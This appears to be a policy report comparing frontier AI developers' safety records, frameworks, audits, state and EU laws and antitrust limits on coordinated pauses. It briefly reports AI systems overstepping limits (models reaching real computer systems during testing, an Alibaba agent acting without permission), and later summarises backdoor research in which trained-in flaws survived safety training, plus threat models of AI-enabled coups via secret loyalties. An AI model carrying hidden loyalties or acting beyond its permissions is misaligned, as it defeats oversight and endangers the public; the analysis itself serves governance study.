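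The companies' scores differed much more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, than by the companies' origins. The forum's six members (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) scored 74 percent on average, compared with 41 percent for the other ten signatories. Joining may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance and lets members share information about risks. But the members also had the largest AI businesses, and so more staff to write the documents that earned points.

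OpenAI and Anthropic stood out on some of the promises most relevant to dangerous models. They were the only companies whose testing covered every risk the White House had listed, and the only ones with agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score for protecting model weights, at two points out of three. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting weights, and the average was 17 percent.

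A company that scored zero was not necessarily careless. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company might keep its security arrangements secret to avoid helping thieves. IBM and Meta were among the eleven, and both gave away the weights of their main models, so they had less to protect.

Some points were also too easy to earn. Companies that didn't make AI-generated images or audio got full marks for labelling them. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues didn't score how the companies behaved before making the promises, so the results can't show that the promises changed anything.

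### What the companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also mixes established and young companies in its ranking. The top three are IBM, which scored 95 out of 100, and two young companies that sell to businesses, Writer and AI21 Labs. The three averaged 78. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15, with xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 each.

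The rankings have changed too fast for a company's kind to explain them, although all three companies at the bottom are specialised labs. Of the six companies scored in every edition since 2023, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter indicators explain some of these losses, but the losses varied widely even among established firms. Meta lost about half its score, while Amazon's and Google's scores barely changed.

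Companies that wrote their own reports for the researchers scored higher, so effort explains part of the variation. It doesn't explain why Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI, since OpenAI submitted a report and Anthropic didn't. Anthropic had published enough to earn nearly every point that OpenAI earned, plus some that OpenAI didn't. The two exceptions were a reward scheme for people who find flaws in the model and a policy on how long the company keeps users' data.

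Anthropic and OpenAI tended to disclose the same things as each other, as did Amazon and Google, which is one hint that similar companies behave alike. One reason may be that a lab whose main product is its model faces different questions from a cloud company. Two pairs are too few to test that idea, and Anthropic and OpenAI may share habits because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

### Safety frameworks

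In a safety framework of the kind promised at the Seoul summit, a company might, for example, commit to strengthening its security before it continues training a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon.

Five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have published a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They are three of the six specialised labs and two of the three established firms. All five frameworks belong to American companies. The three Chinese companies and France's Mistral have none.

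The frameworks differ in who may decide to go ahead with a risky model. The table combines the Future of Life Institute's findings with the text of Anthropic's policy.

| Company | Who decides | What has happened to its promise to pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a designated safety officer; in some cases the board and trust must also approve | Now depends on what competitors do |
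| OpenAI | Company leaders, who can override the safety advisory group | Weakened; requirements can be adjusted if competitors are less careful |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Effectively withdrawn |
| Meta | The framework gives the board no power over releases | Weakened |
| xAI | Nobody specified | No retreat reported |

xAI is the one company with no reported retreat, but one of the institute's reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework has no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The reviewers also complained that companies rarely state their thresholds as numbers. A company that promises to act when a model gives "significant" help to an attacker can decide for itself what counts as significant.

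Two labs and two established firms have all retreated from pledges to pause, so the retreat does not depend on the kind of company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed, and the company had made the clearest promise. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections that each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did.

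Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and revised it that July. The July revision separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry list unilaterally. The two lists can differ widely. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers have protections strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers. Its own plan for such a model is to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of requests.

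Anthropic's promise to delay now applies only to "highly capable" models, and what it must do once a model reaches that level depends on its rivals. Anthropic says a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
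| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| At least one close competitor that can't make the argument | No promise to delay |

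The last row follows from the other two and describes the most dangerous kind of race. A single careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. The first row may not apply often either. Leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index have typically lasted about seven weeks, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. Even if it did, the duty to delay would end as rivals caught up. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it would be free to decide at the time.

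Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger depends on what every developer does. It says that if it stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Gan's race model partly supports this argument, although one lab's restraint still reduced the danger in that model.

Critics reply that if every company waits for the others to stop, none will. They also point out that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise in 2023 if it had meant one, and some people judged the company by the unconditional version. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks at every company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi agrees that Anthropic has more or less given up hard commitments, but prefers an open retreat to one the company might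 have made quietly just before a release. By Anthropic's own account, it had not faced the situation it was worried about when it withdrew the promise, so keeping the promise had not yet required any sacrifice.

Some duties in Anthropic's policy don't depend on competitors. The company must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and show the full text to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it must pay for an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. It can't use contracts to stop former staff from raising safety concerns. If it justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals would create the same danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

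These duties make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing, though they don't require it to stop. Anthropic must get an outside review of the risk report itself only when the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. The trust gained that power in April 2026, in one of four revisions between February and July, so not every change has loosened the policy. But the policy is still voluntary, and the board can change it again after consulting the trust.

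### Accidents in testing and harm to the public

During 2026, models from two specialised labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, and two established firms, Google and Meta, reached real computer systems while their developers were testing them. Neither specialising in AI nor having long experience reliably prevented this. The number of such accidents would be a poor way to rank the companies, because a company that tests its models more often has more chances of an accident, and one that checks its records carefully will find more of them.

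These accidents happened during internal use of models, which the frameworks handle badly. A company can do a great deal of harm with a model before any customer uses it, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that developers still paid too little attention to the risks of internal use.

Reports of harm to the public also involve both labs and established firms. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. A jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta over children's safety. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. At Alibaba, an AI agent acted without permission, though a reviewer thought the company had handled the incident properly.

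Popular chatbots have more conversations that go badly wrong, even if they are no more dangerous to each user. If one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong, a chatbot with a billion conversations a day will produce a hundred such cases daily, while one with a million will produce one every ten days. Size alone would therefore make OpenAI, Google and Meta look worse than a small lab.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic kept two limits, on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, Anthropic refused and lost the contract. This refusal is better evidence of commitment than a published policy, because the company gave up revenue to keep its limits.

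Anthropic's limits gave it little control over how the military used the model. Press reports linked the company's technology to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. According to the Future of Life Institute, Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits because a person made the final decision.

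### Pauses and withheld releases

Companies have been more willing to restrict a finished model than to stop building the next one. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small group of trusted organisations, because the model could find unknown security flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Mythos had found thousands of these flaws, in nearly every major operating system and browser, and a run could cost less than $50. Restricting access probably cost Anthropic some revenue, but it gave the selected organisations time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool.

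Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, in June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the model on national security grounds. NDTV describes the order as a ban on releasing Mythos to foreigners and says the government lifted it on 30 June. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Because the government imposed these restrictions, they shouldn't count towards either lab's record of voluntary caution.

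Several companies, again of both kinds, then slowed their own work. OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, Anthropic paused some of its training environments, and Meta delayed a model. Google announced no pause, but it may have slowed down without saying so, or it may have had fewer problems and so less reason to pause.

The two labs soon returned to the frontier after their pauses. Both released new flagship models in November, although they still limited who could use their most capable systems for cybersecurity.

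Gan's figures suggest that a short pause is also fairly cheap. A company that stops for a few weeks to repair its test systems may be acting responsibly, but that doesn't show it would stop for a year.

Companies have been vaguer about long pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of them wanted the main developers in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could check. None offered to pause first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies could keep such an agreement if they could see each other's progress, but none of these proposals explains how they would do that.

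### Whether the kind of company explains the record

The three established firms in the AI Safety Index average 1.40, and the six specialised labs average 1.21. The difference is small compared with the range among the labs, from Mistral's 0.33 to Anthropic's 2.66. Counting Google DeepMind as a lab, because it began as one, reverses the order. The labs then average 1.33 and the two remaining established firms about 1.10.

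The original difference means little. Of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine companies, 30 give an average of at least 1.40, so three companies chosen at random would do as well as the established firms more than a third of the time.

Nationality fits the grades much better. The five American-owned companies average 1.78, while the three Chinese companies and Mistral average 0.64. Only 3 of the 126 ways to choose five of the nine companies give an average as high as the American one. But American companies are used to publishing voluntary frameworks, while Chinese companies are more likely to follow government rules. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules to make the comparison fairer. The summary can't have removed the problem entirely, because a company gets little credit for precautions it doesn't describe. Regulation alone doesn't explain the grades either, since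 Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI law.

Companies at the frontier also have more to disclose. A developer whose model can't help anyone make a weapon has few test results to publish and no reason to limit access. This could explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest safety scores and Mistral the lowest, but it explains the scores in between poorly. In early August, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI were within three points of each other on the ECI. Their safety scores ranged from DeepSeek's 0.47 to Google's 2.01, and Alibaba, the most capable of the five, scored less than half of what Google did.

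Founders' motives may matter more than their company's age. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and OpenAI and DeepMind had founders who worried about advanced AI before it was a business. These three organisations lead the AI Safety Index. DeepMind's history suggests that an established firm can acquire some of this concern by buying a lab, although Google's size and money have also shaped DeepMind for more than a decade.

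Founders' fears about AI do not reliably predict how much their companies do about safety. Elon Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years and helped found OpenAI before he started xAI, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

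## Safety measures for each kind of developer

Who could make a developer more careful depends largely on what type of developer it is, although type is a poor guide to how careful a developer already is. A large company has directors, shareholders and assets that a court could seize. A specialised lab depends on its backers, the firms that rent it computers, and researchers who could easily find work at a rival. An open project may have nobody to sue or dismiss, so the people who provide its money and machines have the most influence over it.

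### Auditing a few large companies

If only a few big companies can build general-purpose AI, inspectors have few places to visit, and each company can afford the inspection. American policy now relies on this. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary and adds no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company promised to:

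- monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

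The promises require a company to fix problems, but not to stop training or delay a release while it does so. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because the promises include no penalties and no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign, and neither did any foreign company.

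On 3 December the companies met administration officials and agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee meet by then. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but will find it harder to check whether the auditor is any good.

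A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too much. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there normally picked their own auditors, who reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let someone else assign the auditors, but the Accord doesn't require it.

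An annual audit also comes too late for some dangers. A lab might train a model in March and use it internally until June, and the auditor might not arrive until December. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the lab all year and can watch training and internal use as they happen. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Hibbard similarly proposed in 2003 that inspectors join private design teams.

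The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, and moves them after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI labs would need to settle further questions, above all whom evaluators may report to. If evaluators can report only to the lab's managers, they have little more power than an internal safety team. If they can also confirm to rivals that the lab is keeping to an agreed pace, they could give Fudenberg and Koh's firms the visibility they need to restrain each other. But evaluators would learn secrets worth billions to a competitor, so a lab has both honest and dishonest reasons to limit what they see.

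The government does some testing itself. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a Commerce Department centre examine early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, Trump ordered a wider voluntary scheme of the same kind. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this scheme with the lighter approach he took in September.

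Board duties and liability suit large companies better than other developers, but a founder with most of the votes can choose the board, and no company can pay damages greater than it is worth. Someone therefore needs the power to block releases that carry the worst risks. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to create that power as well as liability rules for AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

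### Conditions, charters and staff at specialised labs

A young lab needs other people's money and computers before it has anything to sell, so its backers can attach conditions. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion for its next model, and its investors hold back half until an outside evaluator finishes testing the current one. The lab would lose more by skipping the test than by waiting for it, unless someone else would supply the missing $5 billion.

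That proviso no longer holds for OpenAI or Anthropic. Both have several suppliers and many investors, so if only one supplier imposed a strict condition, it would probably lose the business. The suppliers also build competing models, so a lab could reasonably suspect that a safety condition was meant to slow it down. Such conditions therefore work best early, when a lab has one main backer that has no model of its own.

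Founders can also bind a lab through its charter. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A lab that was sure to keep this promise would have no reason to cut corners on safety to overtake such a project.

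Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, objects that the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or say when one is close. OpenAI could therefore decide for itself whether the promise applied. The trigger also works poorly in a close race. If OpenAI and two rivals each had a 30 percent chance of succeeding within two years, none would pass 50 percent, and OpenAI wouldn't have to help either rival, even though help would relieve the most pressure in that situation.

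Employees who are hard to replace have more influence over a company than its charter does. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. The employees had asked for one specific thing that Google could do without anyone else's cooperation, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

The largest recent letter from AI company staff, "Pacing the Frontier", instead asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of AI development. Published in July 2026, it warned that automated research might speed up AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, prints the full text in *Import AI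 467* and puts the number of signatories at about 1,337. They came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, among others.

The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed the letter, so it is better read as evidence that people throughout the industry see the race as a problem they can't solve separately than as a protest by staff against their managers. It didn't ask any lab to pause, and the signatories didn't threaten to leave.

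Staff pressure may also weaken over time. Employees who own valuable shares lose money if their company stops, and they become easier to replace as AI systems take over more of the research. Legal protection for people who report dangers doesn't depend on how scarce their skills are. Illinois's new safety law will require this protection from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

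### Checks on open and academic projects

Researchers can agree to delay publishing dangerous results, but the delay may be short. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. By August two recent Brown University graduates had built a copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and OpenAI released the original in November.

A publication norm can slow the spread of a method, but it can't guarantee secrecy, because ideas also spread without being published, as DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 showed. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe a more direct route called "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The average was under 700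 exchanges per account, few enough for an account to resemble a busy customer's.

Funders can require more. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it resumed funding in 2017 with an extra review. The pause covered only government-funded work, which was a serious gap, but academic biologists depend heavily on government grants. A public computing centre could similarly refuse computing time to a project that planned to release a model's weights without testing the model. Universities would find this hard to avoid because few own comparable machines.

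An open project with many small donors has no dominant funder, which leaves the company that rents it computers. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, at the efficiency assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, would take

10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ seconds) ≈ 29,000 H100 chips.

A cloud company would notice an order of that size and could ask who the customer was. Governments are already building parts of such a system to keep advanced chips from China. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through foreign data centres, and that Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. The same records could show who was training a very large model, although a developer could avoid detection by splitting the work among several providers that didn't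 compare records.

These checks work only before someone releases the weights. Clark describes a prototype computer worm, built by researchers at Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere, that runs an open-weight model on the chips of the machines it has broken into. About 37 percent of its attacks succeeded from start to finish. The model needs only one data-centre chip, and because the worm runs it on compromised machines, there is no cloud account to close.

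### Laws that apply above a certain size

Legislators want to regulate the most dangerous developers without burdening everyone else, so they have written thresholds into the law. The American thresholds are based on compute and company revenue, while Europe's are based on compute alone.

| Law | Compute that brings a model within the main safety rules | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Dates |
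| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None | In force since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it from 2 August 2026 |

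California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law makes large developers publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk. California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Alphabet earns that much in about a minute, so the law relies mostly on the effect of disclosure on a company's reputation.

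Illinois went further with a law signed on 6 July 2026, the first in any state to require an independent third party to audit a developer's compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which voluntary frameworks handle badly. They must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

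The European rules start at a tenth of the American compute threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold must test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally dangerous.

A revenue test exists because paperwork costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. Compliance that costs $5 million a year takes 1 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but half the revenue of one earning $10 million. However, a lab can build a dangerous system before it sells anything, so a revenue test could miss it.

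Suppose a new lab has raised $3 billion, has no customers, and trains a model with 2×10²⁶ operations. At the efficiency assumed above, training would take about 140 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $280 million, which the lab could easily afford. The lab would be over California's compute threshold, but because it has no revenue, it would count as a "frontier developer" and not a "large" one. When it released the model, it would have to publish a short transparency report covering such things as the model's intended uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It wouldn't have to publish a safety framework, and Illinois wouldn't require an audit. If it used the model only to build a better one, it wouldn't have to publish the transparency report either. If it offered the model in Europe, the European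 threshold would apply regardless of its revenue.

The same model built inside Google would be subject to every duty, because California combines the revenue of all companies under common control. A rich firm therefore can't avoid the law by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. California doesn't count the revenue of an investor without control, so Google could own 14 percent of the new lab without making the lab "large".

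An efficient developer can also stay below the American compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 6×10²⁴, which is a seventeenth of that threshold and also below the European one. If its successor, K2.6, took twice as many operations, it would pass the European threshold but reach only an eighth of the American one. Yet K2.6 scored slightly higher on the ECI than OpenAI's GPT-5 had eight months earlier. University projects are even less likely to reach the American threshold, since Isambard-AI would have to train one model for nearly a year and a half to do so.

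Regulators could decide which developers to cover by their spending on AI research instead of their revenue, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in 2025. That would cover a lab with $3 billion and no customers, but not a developer that needed little money. Regulators could also base the decision on tests of what a model can do, but they would then need to test many models to find the few that mattered.

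Congress may change all of this with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. The bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. These requirements might cover a lab that did not release its best model.

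The companies' main complaint is that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small businesses. Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, made this case at a debate that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that a three-year freeze on state laws would be far too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia had proposed a Utah law with California's thresholds, but the bill failed after the White House called it "unfixable".

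### When rivals may agree to slow down

Labs might want to agree on precautions before a law imposes them on every developer, but American competition law could stop them. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

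Felstead thinks most cooperation between labs on safety would pass this test. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and labs could probably also share incident reports or design tests together. A joint pause is riskier because models are the labs' product, so agreeing not to develop them looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead considers four versions of a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs stop work on similar models when one model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

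| Version | What the labs do | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | They promise each other to pause if any lab's model fails | Considerable; a court might condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same auditor to pause when told that any lab's model has failed | Real, but a court might be persuaded to weigh the benefits |
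| Legal requirement | They obey a law that tells them to pause | None |

The legally safest options are a non-binding agreement and one that requires a new law. Binding agreements that labs could make on their own carry the most legal risk.

Courts have reason to be suspicious when AI labs agree to slow down. If three labs agree not to release better models for a year, they save billions on research and can keep their prices up, whether they want to prevent a disaster or just avoid competing with each other. Gan points out that even the pace that is best for the labs as a group would ignore losses to everyone else, so their agreement might protect the public too little and still be too profitable for the labs.

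Felstead suggests changing the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees the rule of reason for many joint research projects and lowers damages for companies that notify the government. If a court found that a project had cost customers $1 billion, the companies would normally owe three times that, but those that had given notice would owe only the $1 billion. The law's protections don't cover agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and outside review.

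He also favours an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would extend that law through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The extension would help labs warn each other about hackers, but wouldn't clearly cover a warning that a model had deceived its testers.

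Regulators could act without Congress. Until December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had guidelines that treated some research partnerships as safe from antitrust challenge if at least three other independent groups were doing comparable work. A partnership on frontier research between two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have failed that test, so new guidelines would need a rule written for AI safety. Labs can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan. The department may decline to answer, and even if it answers favourably, it can later change its mind and customers can still sue.

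The Accord does not solve this problem. Its signatories promised to meet and agree on standards, but the president's signature doesn't exempt them from the Sherman Act. They can probably discuss how to test a model, but discussing how long to delay one would be legally riskier. Felstead mentions the Defense Production Act as a possible way round this. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives companies that follow them some protection from competition law.

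### The danger of a single leader

A government could give one developer enough of a lead to be careful, instead of getting rivals to cooperate. The main objection is that whoever controlled that developer could use its AI to take power and never give it up.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and others to obey them, and many coups have failed because enough people refused. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group would no longer need anyone's consent. The paper identifies three ways this could happen:

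- Leaders replace staff who might refuse an unlawful order with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into a system, which behaves normally until it is in widespread use, perhaps in the armed forces.
- A few people have exclusive access to systems that are much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour from the larger models. The behaviour is much simpler than a loyalty that could support a coup, and the researchers trained it in deliberately, but the result shows that normal behaviour in tests isn't proof of safety.

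A coup by an AI company is unlikely soon, because the company has no army and soldiers still control the weapons. This is less reassuring about a future in which armed forces rely on AI as much as offices do. A head of government who controlled the only advanced AI project could also pose this danger, and would already command the army and police.

People who favour a single project think government is the best place for this power. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a private company shouldn't control superintelligence and that the American state has courts, elections and a military chain of command to restrain whoever controls it. Hadshar and Davidson replied later that year in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They agreed that a merger would reduce racing among Western labs but thought it might make China race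 harder. They were unsure whether it would improve security, and tentatively opposed it mainly because they thought it would concentrate power.

Having several projects helps only if they can stop each other. Suppose the head of each project has a 5 percent chance of being someone who would attempt a takeover. With one project, if 60 percent of attempts succeed, the chance of a successful takeover is 3 percent. With three projects, the chance that at least one leader would try rises to 14 percent. If strong rivals cut the success rate to 10 percent, the chance of a successful takeover falls to about 1.4 percent. But if they cut it only to 30 percent, that chance is about 4.3 percent, higher than with one project. A lab that could improve its own systems very quickly might leave its rivals too weak to stop it, so the old disagreement about rapid self-improvement matters here too.

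Arbel and Tokson doubt that any leader would stay far enough ahead to dominate permanently, because knowledge of AI spreads so fast. This also weakens the case for favouring one developer, because that developer would need a long lead to have time for safety. They think a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. A government that tried to protect its lead through secrecy would also hide the project from the legislators, judges and journalists who might restrain it.

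### Reducing both dangers

Some measures reduce racing by concentrating power, while others spread power but make it harder for anyone to slow down. The table shows the likely direction of each effect, based on the race models and the arguments about coups.

| Measure | Effect on racing | Effect on concentrated power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging the leading labs | Less at home, perhaps more abroad | More |
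| Releasing the best models' weights | Probably more, because leads shrink | Less, but misuse becomes easier |
| A legal speed limit for every developer | Much less | Less, if someone also checks the enforcer |
| Embedded evaluators who report outside the lab | Less, because rivals can verify each other's pace | Less, because plots are harder to hide |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Little | Less |
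| Protection for staff who report dangers | Slightly less | Less |

A common speed limit helps most with both problems, because it keeps several developers in the field and stops any of them from gaining a decisive lead by rushing. But the agency that enforced it would know every lab's secrets and could favour one lab, so it would need to answer to more than one branch of government, and preferably to more than one country. Embedded evaluators do less on their own, but labs can accept them now, without a new law or an agreement between competitors.

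Davidson and colleagues also propose giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems, so that no single group has exclusive access. This conflicts with the security reasons for restricting models such as Anthropic's Mythos. A developer could manage the conflict by giving access to the executive branch, legislators' technical staff and outside researchers, but not to the public.

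Most of these checks wouldn't apply to a government project. California and Illinois can't regulate a federal laboratory, and the Accord covers only the companies that signed it. If the federal government took over the leading lab, Congress would have to write new inspection rules while the president controlled access to the system.
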